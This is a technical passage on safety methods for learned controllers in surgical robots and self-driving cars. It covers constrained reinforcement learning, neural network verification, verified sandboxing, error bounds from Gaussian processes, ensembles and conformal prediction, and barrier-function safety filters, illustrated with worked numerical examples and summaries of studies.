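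The strictness of a probability limit depends on the period it covers. A controller that runs ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so requiring it to satisfy a safety condition with 99.9% probability at each step permits an average of 36 violations an hour. The formula does not distinguish 36 separate violations from a single stretch of 3.6 seconds, although the difference matters.

A limit on an average can miss a single dangerous event. If a robot touches tissue 9,999 times with 0.5 newtons and once with 50, the average is only about 0.505 newtons, even though the 50-newton contact could tear an organ. Average limits suit effects that accumulate, such as wear, discomfort or lost time.

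The kind of limit a safety requirement needs depends mainly on whether a single violation can cause lasting harm and whether the system can recover from a brief one.

| Requirement | Suitable limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out of vessels and nerves | Hard, with a margin for tracking error | One contact may be irreversible |
| Pivot at the incision | Hard, with a small tolerance | Exact equality is impossible, but a large offset can tear tissue |
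| Force on tissue | Hard for the peak | One strong pull can do the damage |
| Instruments in view | Probability, plus a stop if the view is lost for long | A brief loss is harmless if the robot waits |
| Delay | Hard, with a stop when a command comes late | The stopping distance depends on the longest delay |
| Following distance | Hard, within the assumed braking limits | Braking keeps the gap safe if the assumptions hold |
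| Hidden pedestrians | Probability | The absolute worst case would stop all traffic |
| Traffic law | Hard, with ranked exceptions | Some rules override others |
| Smoothness, comfort, progress | Average cost | Small losses add up and none is dangerous alone |

The row for hidden pedestrians is the most open to dispute. RSS handles them with a hard limit under an assumed top speed, which is easier to check and enforce than a probability. A probability would better reflect what the car doesn't know, and it could differ between a school street and a motorway. But somebody would have to choose δ, stating explicitly what risk of hitting a child is acceptable, and then find enough data to show that the car meets it.

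## Training under constraints and verifying the trained network

Reinforcement learning can produce a harmful policy if the reward for finishing a task outweighs the penalty for causing harm. Engineers can build a limit on harm into the training, or check the finished network before anyone uses it. In one study of colonoscopy, described below, only combining the two methods produced policies that passed every check.

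### A budget for harm

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available commands, the probability of each next state and the reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and command. The constrained version adds a cost c for each step and a budget C, and looks for the policy π that does the following:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ C

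J_r is the expected total reward over an episode (one run of the task), and J_c is the expected total cost. Brunke and colleagues place limits on expected cost at the lowest of their three safety levels, where training encourages a policy to respect the constraint but does not guarantee that it will.

Training algorithms improve a network by many small adjustments that raise a single score. The Lagrangian method therefore puts the budget into the score:

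L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − C)

Here λ is a price per unit of cost and is never negative. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate J_r and J_c.
2. Adjust the policy to raise L at the current price.
3. Change the price to λ + α(J_c − C), where α is a small step size, or to zero if the result is negative.

The multiplier λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Suppose a robotic endoscope has only two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 and touches the bowel wall for 800 time steps per procedure. The careful one earns 8 and touches it for 350. The budget is 500 time steps, and α is 0.00001. The term λC is the same for both policies, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

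| Round | Price λ | Fast: 10 − 800λ | Careful: 8 − 350λ | Choice | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | Fast | +0.003 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 7.6 | 6.95 | Fast | +0.003 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 5.2 | 5.9 | Careful | −0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 6.4 | 6.43 | Careful | −0.0015 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 7.6 | 6.95 | Fast | +0.003 |

From round 2 onwards, the choices repeat in the order fast, careful, careful. The average is exactly 500 contact steps, so a hospital that used the policies in these proportions would meet the budget, although one patient in three would have 800. Real training changes one network gradually instead of switching between two finished ones, but the number of contact steps can rise above and fall below the budget in a similar way.

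### How an average hides rare damage

Because the budget limits an average, a policy can also meet it despite a rare disaster. If a policy touches the wall for 200 steps in each of 99 procedures and gets stuck against it for 20,000 steps in the hundredth, its average is 398 steps, which is within the budget of 500, while a policy that touches the wall for 510 steps in every procedure would exceed the budget.

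The definition of the cost matters too. If each step of contact has a cost of 1, a push that perforates the bowel in a single step adds no more cost than a light touch. Many algorithms also discount later costs. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, contact at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as contact at the start.

Engineers could instead limit the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes, which is 20,000 in the example. But the average calculated during training includes only the episodes that were sampled. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of appearing in a batch of 1,000.

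### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification covers inputs that never came up in training or testing. An engineer specifies a region of inputs, for example all sensor readings within a certain error of the true value, and a set of unsafe outputs. The verifier tries to prove that no input in the region leads to an unsafe output. If it finds an input that does, it returns that input as a counterexample. It may also run out of time before finding either a proof or a counterexample.

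Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and an output y, a steering command that must not exceed 0.8:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

h₁ and h₂ are ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The simplest verifier calculates the smallest and largest possible value at each stage. If the resulting range for y is too wide to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the input range and repeats the calculation on each part.

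| Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Bounds on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 | Undecided, so split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | Undecided, so split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.75 | Proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.25 to 0.5 | Proved |

The largest value y actually takes is 0.5, at x = 0.5. The first bounds are too wide because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, when both depend on x. If the limit were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the verifier could return x = 0.5 as a counterexample.

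Newer verifiers track the shared input by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, h₂ is at least 0.5(x − 0.5), so y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This bound is the exact maximum, and finding it requires no splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to express control problems in a form that one widely used verifier of this kind can handle, and how to train networks that are easier to verify.

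Larger networks are much harder to verify. Each ReLU is either on or off, so every additional unit can double the number of patterns an exact verifier may have to consider. The general problem is NP-hard (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). Bounding methods are faster but sometimes fail to prove a true property.

Most of these tools also check only one decision at a time. A policy can keep every command within a limit and still gradually reach an unsafe state over a hundred steps. Ruling that out requires a system model that predicts the state after each command, and the verifier's bounds on that state tend to widen with every step. Of the methods that Marzari and colleagues tabulate, only three cover more than one step.

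### Tissue retraction and colonoscopy

An early surgical application was tissue retraction, in which an instrument pulls tissue aside to expose what lies beneath. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) simulated part of a kidney operation in which the instrument had to approach a tumour hidden under fat, grasp the fat and lift it. The policy received the positions of the instrument and its current target, the distance between them and whether the gripper was closed. It could move the instrument by 0.5 mm along each axis at every step.

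Pore and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the instrument left a safe workspace or the arm touched an organ, which amounts to setting the weight λ in advance. They did not use a cost budget because they expected it to weaken performance. They then checked the trained policy against 11 workspace limits. For each limit, their verifier split the region of inputs into small pieces to calculate the violation rate, which is the share of the region where the policy would choose a forbidden movement.

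The average violation rate was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it. The penalty had almost no effect on the task, as the visible share of the tumour was 0.41 with it and 0.42 without it. Nine of the limits had no violations, but the limit on the side of the spinal column, where a collision could do some of the worst harm, had a violation rate of 24.4%.

Training on only some of the limits could increase violations of the others. One policy trained on three limits had no violations on the spinal side but broke another limit over its entire region, compared with 29.8% of the region for the policy trained without any penalty. Pore and colleagues suggest that a policy may compensate for one restriction by moving unsafely elsewhere.

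They describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This claim is too strong, because the rate measures a share of the possible inputs, and a robot does not encounter all inputs equally often. If it spent half its time in the 3% of inputs that lead to violations, it would choose a forbidden movement half the time. The safer policy rarely reached the dangerous states in 1,000 simulated procedures, but that is evidence from testing, not a proof.

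The second study set an actual limit on cost and used verification to select policies. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained policies to steer a camera capsule through simulated colons. They reduced each image to a grid of 16 brightness values, partly to keep verification manageable. The capsule moved forward at 3 mm/s, and the policy could turn it up, down, left or right, or keep it straight. Each time step in contact with the wall added 1 to the cost, which was limited to 500.

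A bright area in the image usually means that the wall is close. Corsi and colleagues therefore required the policy not to turn towards an edge of the grid that was bright (0.8 to 1) when the rest of the grid was darker (0 to 0.6). They trained 5,000 policies and kept the 300 best for each training method. The table shows how many of these policies broke each rule.

| Rule | Ordinary training | Training with a cost budget |
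|---|---|---|
| Do not turn up towards a bright upper edge | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Do not turn down towards a bright lower edge | 246 | 198 |
| Do not turn left towards a bright left edge | 80 | 53 |
| Do not turn right towards a bright right edge | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that passed all four rules | 0 | 3 |

Both methods reached the end of all four simulated colons every time, so the navigation success rate did not reflect these failures. In one case, changing one of the 16 values by 0.18 turned a safe command into a dangerous one. Choosing 3 policies out of 300 does not weaken the proofs about them, because each proof covers every input in the stated region. Choosing them by ordinary test scores would be cherry-picking, since the best of 300 scores is partly luck.

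However, the four rules cover only a narrow range of images. None applies to an image with one square at a brightness of 0.7, for example. The rules also allow the policy to keep going straight, and because the capsule never stops moving forward, a policy could pass every check and still hit the wall. Brightness is also only an indirect measure of distance, and a wet reflection or a dim lamp can make it inaccurate.

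Five years after the first of these studies, few surgical researchers verify their policies. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) reviewed 220 studies in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*. Fewer than 3% of applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation aligned with regulation, and none reported a reinforcement-learned policy operating autonomously in a living patient. Some researchers leave the policy unverified and put a safety filter around it, as Hu and colleagues do in *SSP*.

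Work on navigation inside the gut has moved to richer inputs and more realistic tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Follow-the-Leader Robotic Endoscopic Navigation via Synthetic Data* (2026) trains in simulation but estimates depth from the camera image. *StenoVLA-3D* (2026) tests navigation through narrowed passages on recordings from an artificial gut, and cites earlier work that tested learned steering in pigs. In *ColoACT*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) developed a policy that uses colour and depth images to control a self-propelled endoscope. These steps towards clinical use make verification harder because the inputs are far larger than a grid of 16 numbers.

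### From brightness values to camera images

Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a child stepping off a kerb, so verifiers usually take one image and check the network on every image whose pixels each differ from it by at most a small amount. This works for sensor noise but not for fog or darkness, because a limit large enough to include the same road at night also includes images that no camera could produce.

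Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, found a way round this for steering networks in a driving simulator. They rendered the same view twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or under a low sun, and blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The verifier then has to cover one unknown number, the strength s, at each position along the road. For a highway and an arterial road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear weather only and another on all four conditions. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs.

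They also needed a limit on steering that corresponded to staying in the lane. The car had 0.668 m to spare on each side. If a steering error Δδ lasts for T seconds at speed v in a car with wheelbase L, the car drifts sideways by about

y = v²T²Δδ/(2L)

At 8.9 m/s and T = 1.85 seconds, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 m. Ghalan and colleagues chose T to fit the highway laps and kept it for the other road. A network passed if the verifier could prove that its average change in steering from clear weather along the route stayed below this tolerance for every combination of strengths.

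The proofs agreed with simulated driving in 10 of 12 cases, excluding clear weather, where there was nothing to compare. In the other two, the network failed verification but drove successfully in simulation. No network that passed verification left its lane, although one came right up to the limit. Ghalan and colleagues found that fog and darkness could push the average steering error over the tolerance when their strength varied along the road, but not when it was uniform. Loose bounds alone therefore do not explain the failed verifications.

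They claim that a network can pass under the tested conditions and still fail between them. For the clear-weather network on the arterial road, the steering error was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog but 1.01 times at 41% strength. Under a low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at 60%. The network would have passed a check at full strength alone in both cases, but in both the car left its lane on every lap.

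But the car drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance, so the worse result at partial strength does not explain why it left the lane. Averaging may have hidden the errors that did. If a network drifts left on one bend and right on another, the two errors cancel in the average even though the car leaves its lane twice. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the car under the intermediate conditions.

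The method covers steering at a constant speed in a simulator, and the proof includes no other traffic. A blend of a clear image and a foggy one may differ from real thin fog. The method could not include rain because the simulator renders it with random changes over time.

Network size is a further obstacle to verification. Ghalan and colleagues first trained a larger network, then trained smaller ones to copy it so that they would be small enough for the verifier to handle. Many newer policies, including the one in *ColoACT*, are transformers. The only tool that Marzari and colleagues list for transformers is not ready for use on reinforcement-learned policies.

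### A proof that limits what the learner may try

Engineers can prove which commands are safe in each state and let the learner choose only among those, instead of verifying the network itself. This approach, called verified sandboxing, allows a network of any size because the proof does not depend on the network.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) starts from a system model that consists of the commands the controller may choose and differential equations for the resulting motion. A theorem prover checks that no sequence of permitted commands can lead to a collision. Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* gives the example of a car approaching a stopped one. The car may accelerate only if its distance from the stopped car is at least the RSS gap, with the time between commands as the response time. The required distance is 17.35 m for a car that is travelling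 at 10 m/s, receives a command every 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s². The learner may therefore accelerate or brake at 20 m but only brake at 14 m.

Software derived from the proof runs two checks. A controller monitor removes commands that the proof does not allow. A model monitor compares the system's last movement with what the equations predict. Suppose the equations predict that a car braking for half a second will slow from 10 m/s to 7.5 m/s. If it is still travelling at 9.5 m/s, perhaps because of ice, the system model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. The learner is then allowed to try any command, since a restriction based on a false model might block the command that would avoid a crash.

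Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, with one car following another. They started the trained policies from 12,848 states in which a crash was avoidable.

| Training steps | Crashes, ordinary learning | Crashes, sandboxed | Sandboxed runs that kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,644 | 0 | 289 |
| 10,000 | 10,462 | 0 | 310 |
| 100,000 | 10,492 | 0 | 473 |

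The zeros confirm the theorem, but the sandboxed policy fell too far behind the other car in more than 96% of runs. The ordinary learner was also a weak baseline, because it still crashed in over 80% of runs after 100,000 steps. When Fulton and Platzer made the model wrong by randomly shifting the cars' relative position in 5% of steps, the sandboxed policies crashed from 3 to 7 of the starting states. That number rose to 41 when the shifts occurred in half of all steps.

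A mismatch can be detected only after the car has moved, which may be too late. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the controller several candidate models. The controller may choose only commands that are safe under all of them, and it discards a model once observation contradicts it. In a cruise control test with an unknown error in the acceleration, this method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for the earlier method. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also builds on the 2018 framework.

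The new guarantee holds if one of the candidate models is accurate throughout. A car that has discarded its model of an icy road after braking well on dry asphalt would have no protection when it reached a frozen bridge. Fulton and Platzer describe a variant that restores all the models at the start of each stage of a drive, such as a crossing after a junction, but a car can also reach ice partway through a stage.

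Both versions also assume that the controller can observe the full state. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the 2018 method works on a symbolic state space of named quantities such as position and speed, which a real car would have to get from cameras and other sensors. If those sensors miss a pedestrian, the car's movements still agree with the equations, so the model monitor gives no warning.

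## Estimating how wrong a learned model can be

A proof about a controller usually holds only while the system model is accurate or its error stays below a known limit. If y is the quantity that the model predicts, such as the position of an instrument tip a moment from now, and ŷ is the prediction, the controller needs a bound e such that

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ e

The controller then adds the error bound e to its safety margin. If predictions of the tip's position can be wrong by 1.2 mm and the margin around an artery is 2 mm, the controller must plan to keep the tip at least 3.2 mm from the artery. A bound that is too small invalidates the safety proof, while one that is too large can keep the robot away from the tissue it should treat.

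Gaussian process methods derive a bound on the model's error from an assumption about how smooth the true function is. Ensembles of networks estimate the bound from how much the networks' predictions disagree, and conformal prediction calculates it from a record of past errors.

### Gaussian processes and assumed smoothness

A Gaussian process needs measurements, a limit on their noise, and a kernel, which is a formula for how similar the outputs should be at two nearby inputs. With μ(x) for its prediction at input x and σ(x) for the width of its uncertainty band there, the error bound has the form

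|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every x in a region, with probability at least 1 − δ

where f is the unknown function. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) calls such a bound uniform. A controller needs this property because it uses the bound to decide where to go next, and the bound must still hold when it gets there.

The factor β depends on an assumed limit B on the roughness of f, which mathematicians measure with the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm. Its role is easiest to see without noise. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the bound for this case, which in terms of B reads

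|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) √(B² − ‖s‖²)

Here s is the curve with the smallest norm that passes through all the measurements, and P(x) depends only on the kernel and on where the measurements lie. If f is a robot's cable error in millimetres, with P(x) = 0.1, ‖s‖ = 3 and B = 5, the prediction is wrong by at most 0.4 mm. If the true norm of f is 10, the error could be 0.95 mm, and this could not be detected from the measurements alone, because a finite set of them gives only a lower limit on the norm.

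Engineers have no dependable way to choose B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) that engineers cannot derive it from what they normally know about a machine. The researchers studied a popular family of algorithms that tune controllers while trying only safe settings. As far as they know, every earlier implementation had replaced the calculated β with a rule-of-thumb value, usually 2, which voids the guarantee. In their simulations, either this shortcut or a wrong value of B could make the bounds fail. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) also describes the choice of B as largely unsolved.

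Wenzel and colleagues offer a partial solution. As measurements become denser, the norm of s rises and levels off, and their method extrapolates the final value from how quickly this happens. The method needs noise-free measurements and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. These conditions may hold for a network that copies a slow controller on a computer, but measurements on living tissue are noisy.

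Other researchers change the assumption. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) treats f as a random draw from the Gaussian process itself, which removes B but requires the kernel to describe the real machine well. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) allows for uncertainty about the kernel's settings. Fiedler and colleagues prefer a limit on slope. If the force on an instrument is measured as 1 newton at one depth, with an error of at most 0.1 newtons, and rises by at most 0.5 newtons per millimetre, the true force 2 mm deeper is at most 2.1 newtons. An engineer can check a slope limit against physical knowledge or a detailed simulation much more easily than a limit on an RKHS norm.

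All these bounds are least convincing where the system's behavior changes abruptly, because measurements on one side of the change are little help in predicting what happens on the other. For example, the force on a surgical instrument drops when the instrument breaks through a membrane, and a car's grip drops when the car moves from asphalt onto ice.

### Ensembles and disagreement

An ensemble consists of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, and sometimes from different parts of the data. It outputs the average and spread of their predictions. The method assumes that the networks will disagree where they are wrong, but no theorem guarantees this.

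Five networks that learn how hard a car can brake from the same dry-road data might predict between 7.8 and 8.2 m/s² on ice that looks like asphalt to the camera. The true value is about 1 m/s². All five are badly wrong despite the small spread in their predictions, because the data they share includes no icy roads.

Ensembles remain popular because they work with images and large datasets, for which exact Gaussian processes become slow. The spread of their predictions can help a controller rank situations from familiar to strange, but it is a poor basis for claims about rare accidents. Cheng (2021) showed in *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* that widely used uncertainty models can be highly inaccurate on rare events.

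### Conformal prediction and past errors

Conformal prediction works with any trained predictor, including an ensemble. It needs calibration cases that were not used in training and whose true outcomes are known. From these it computes a number q that the next error should exceed with probability at most ε, which the user chooses. The method relies on the calibration cases and the new case being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable.

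With K calibration errors sorted from smallest to largest, q is the error in position

k = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 errors and a miss rate of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of them it does not exceed q. With fewer than 19 cases, k would be larger than K, and no finite bound at 5% would exist.

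This argument requires no assumptions about smoothness or the shape of the error distribution, and a bad predictor gets a large q. But the 95% is an average in two ways. First, it averages over calibration sets. About 1% of calibration sets of size 99 would give a bound that covers fewer than 89% of future cases. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a stricter version that allows for such unlucky sets. Second, it averages over situations. A bound that always holds by day but only half the time at night would still reach 95% if a tenth of the trips took place at night.

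The calculation also covers only one prediction. If a manoeuvre has 100 steps and each has a 5% chance of a miss, at least one miss may be very likely. One solution is to split the risk equally, allowing 0.05% per step. The chance of any miss is then at most 5%, whether or not the steps are independent. But k is at most K only if (K + 1) × 0.0005 is at least 1, so the engineer needs at least 1,999 calibration cases. With exactly 1,999, the bound is the largest error among them. Twenty recordings of 100 steps would not be enough, even though they contain 2,000 errors, because errors within one recording tend to be similar.

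Alternatively, the engineer can record only the largest error in each trajectory, as Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) do in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. With 99 recorded manoeuvres, the 95th smallest of these maxima bounds the error at all 100 steps of the next manoeuvre with 95% probability. The same bound applies to every step, so it may be needlessly wide at the start, when predictions are usually most accurate.

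Even then, the error may exceed the bound on one manoeuvre in 20. This does not always cause harm, since the error may point away from the artery or the pedestrian, but that is not reliable enough for surgery or driving. Reducing the rate to 1 in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 recorded manoeuvres.

### When the controller changes the data

A controller can break exchangeability by acting on its predictions. Suppose a car records how pedestrians behave, calculates a bound on its prediction error and starts to keep a larger distance. Pedestrians who notice this may cross where they used to wait. The old recordings would then no longer match their behaviour, and new recordings would lead to a new bound, which would change the car's behaviour again. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the calibration data and the data encountered in operation.

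This feedback can make a bound too small or too large. Binny and Dixit simulated it with small groups of vehicles that predict and avoid each other. With three vehicles and a target miss rate of 10%, the bound from a single calibration failed in 40.4% of predictions. With two vehicles and a target of 15%, it failed in only 0.3%, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck.

To fix this, they repeat the calibration after each change of behaviour until the bound settles. When they also retrained the predictor, the miss rate with three vehicles fell to 7.1% and the collision rate fell from 2.33% to zero. Without retraining, the bound began to drift again in later rounds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that the guarantee applies only after the process has settled, which may never happen, and that the car has to drive safely in the meantime.

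They instead enlarge the bound before each change of policy. Suppose the current bound is 2 m, and new recordings suggest that 0.8 m would be enough under the current policy. If the pedestrian's path can shift by at most 0.5 m for every metre by which the bound changes, the next bound r must satisfy

r ≥ 0.8 + 0.5(2 − r)

The smallest solution is 1.2 m. The car can then record again and reduce the bound further. In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian's path stayed within this method's bound often enough to meet the 90% target. A bound from a single calibration was about 30% smaller, but the path stayed within it in almost no runs.

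The enlarged bound requires knowing how strongly people can react to the car and starting with a bound that is already safe. Both are much easier to obtain in a simulation than on a street. The shift isn't always large. In a second simulation, with quadcopters that had learned to avoid each other, no method led to a collision.

Choosing the most ambitious of many policies that look safe causes a related problem, because it favours policies whose risk the data understate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits how much more often a new policy may choose any command than a known safe policy does. It then estimates the new policy's risk by giving more weight to recorded commands that the new policy would choose more often than the safe one. Its tests covered medical questions and molecule design, not robots.

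### Adaptive methods and their weaker guarantee

Adaptive conformal methods keep adjusting the bound during operation. At each step t, the software uses a working miss rate αₜ to calculate the bound, observes whether the bound held, and updates the rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

The target miss rate is α, the step size is λ, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the bound, and a success raises the rate by 0.01. Four successes cancel one miss, so the share of misses settles at one in five.

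This holds for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not, but only as a long-run average. Starting from αₜ = 0.2 with these settings, the average after T steps can differ from the target by up to 17/T. That is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100, so a 100-step manoeuvre could have a miss rate of 37%. The misses could also all occur in a row, just as the instrument passes the artery. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise criticises adaptive methods for generally giving no guarantee about the probability of safe control.

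*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the update rule to a safety filter, a component that checks each command before the machine carries it out. A network uses a camera image to assign each command a safety value, which should be positive if the system can still avoid failure. The filter subtracts an error bound from this value. If the result is too low, a second learned policy, trained to stay safe, takes over from the task policy.

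The filter was tested on two simulated tasks. In the first, a car seen from above had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, sometimes with random changes to its speed or steering that were absent from training. In the second, called CarGoal, the car also had to avoid movable cubes. The baseline was the same filter with a fixed threshold instead of an adaptive bound. The table shows the share of time steps in which the safety value was below the required level, for a target miss rate of 20%.

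| Task | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles, as in training | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Random speed | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Random steering | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Random speed and steering | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| CarGoal | 28.7% | 14.0% | 3.6% |

In the first task, part of the improvement may come from more frequent intervention, since under normal conditions the adaptive filter used the safe policy about twice as often as the baseline did. In CarGoal the two filters intervened about equally often, so the adaptive filter's interventions must have been better timed. The car reached about one goal per run there with either filter, compared with almost six without one.

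A more serious limitation is that these violations are steps at which the network's own safety value was too low, not collisions. The filter also measures its errors largely against the same network's output one step later. If the network failed to recognise an obstacle, its values could remain high and consistent until the crash. Huriot and colleagues also do not assume the safe policy is always safe.

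### Conformal control from camera images

Camera images are harder to handle because no one has defined a state for the controller to predict. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and a second to predict how a command changes those numbers. For the three tasks with safety constraints, the list had 5 to 12 numbers, plus their latest changes. They then used conformal prediction to bound the prediction error, splitting the risk equally over the steps of a plan. Their planner, SLS², looks for commands that remain safe for every error within the bound.

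In simulation, a two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. Each method had about 35 trials per task. The baselines included the same planner without the error bound, a learned safety filter with a fixed threshold, and a planner with a penalty for leaving familiar states. The table shows the share of trials with a safety violation.

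| Method | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS², with error bound | 0% | 5.7% | 0% |
| Same planner, no error bound | 0% | 69.4% | 30.6% |
| Learned safety filter | 0% | 100% | 62.9% |
| Penalty for unfamiliar states | 100% | 100% | 42.9% |
| No safety constraint | 100% | 100% | 45.7% |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison because they differ mainly in the error bound. The bound made a large difference for the cube and the rope, and the rope is the closest of the three to soft tissue.

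The formal guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. The allowed miss rate was 10% for the arm and the cube but 40% for the rope, so the guarantee for the rope was at most 60%. Each guarantee covers a single plan of 5 or 10 steps, not a whole trial, in which the controller makes a new plan at every step. The calibration data came from the same expert recordings used to train the models. Networks usually make smaller errors on their training data, so the bound may be too small for new recordings.

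The feedback problem also arises here, because the planner chooses different commands from the expert in the recordings. Nath and colleagues therefore keep the plan within a region that contains 90% of the calibration states, which makes exchangeability more plausible but does not establish it. They tested the planner on a real pair of arms with a rope, but only without the safety constraints.

### A new patient and a new city

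Each method can fail in its own way when a robot meets a new patient or a car enters a new city.

| Method | New patient | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Scar tissue is stiffer than the assumed limit allows, or a cut causes a sudden change | Grip changes abruptly on tram rails or ice |
| Ensemble | All networks mistake an unusual vessel for a common one | All networks misread an unfamiliar road marking in the same way |
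| Conformal prediction | The patient differs from those in the calibration set | Streets and driving habits differ from those in the calibration set |

Conformal prediction may have far fewer cases to work with than measurements, since ten thousand force readings from 20 patients come from only 20 livers. To bound the error for a new patient, an engineer should take the largest error from each operation. The bound for a 5% miss rate is then the largest of those 20 errors. The new patient must also come from the same population. If the calibration patients all had healthy livers, the bound is not reliable for a scarred one.

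A company that has driven in five cities has only five cases for estimating its model's error in a sixth. Even the largest of the five errors would be an upper bound on the error there with a probability of just 5/6, and only if the cities were exchangeable. They probably aren't, because companies choose where to operate.

The car company can drive in the new city with a safety driver, record thousands of trips and calibrate on those, so that the next case is another trip in the same city. It would have to repeat this when the seasons change, or when its own cars become common enough to alter the traffic. A surgical team cannot rehearse on the same patient. Gentle probing at the start can update a Gaussian process, but the limit on smoothness still has to come from other patients.

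Adaptive methods also suit a fleet of cars better than a surgical robot, because an average over millions of steps is of little use to a patient whose operation has only a few dangerous moments. Another option is to keep the controller close to its training data, as a safety layer in *Safe Control of Robotic Systems under Uncertainty* does. A car can often do this by staying off roads outside its operational design domain. A surgical robot cannot choose the patient's anatomy, so if that anatomy is unlike the training data, the robot can only stop or return control to the surgeon.

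## Safety filters based on barrier functions

A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that keeps the system in the safe set. As with verified sandboxing, the policy itself does not have to be proven safe. Filters based on barrier functions use only the current state and its rate of change, so they need much less computation than filters that plan many steps ahead. They still need a bound on the model error, for example from a Gaussian process or conformal prediction.

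### The barrier condition

Let h be positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The barrier condition has the same form as the limit on approach speed that Marinho and colleagues set near no-go zones. It lets h decrease, but more slowly the closer h is to zero:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The gain γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If h falls as fast as the rule allows, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. If h starts at 2 mm and the gain is 2 per second, h is 0.27 mm after one second and 0.04 mm after two. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also uses a constant gain, although the theory allows γh to be replaced with any increasing function of h that equals zero when h is zero.

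To turn this into a limit on commands, the filter needs the system model. Most work assumes that the command enters it linearly, so that dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the motion without any command and g the effect of the command. By the chain rule, the condition becomes

∇h·g(x)u ≥ −γh − ∇h·f(x)

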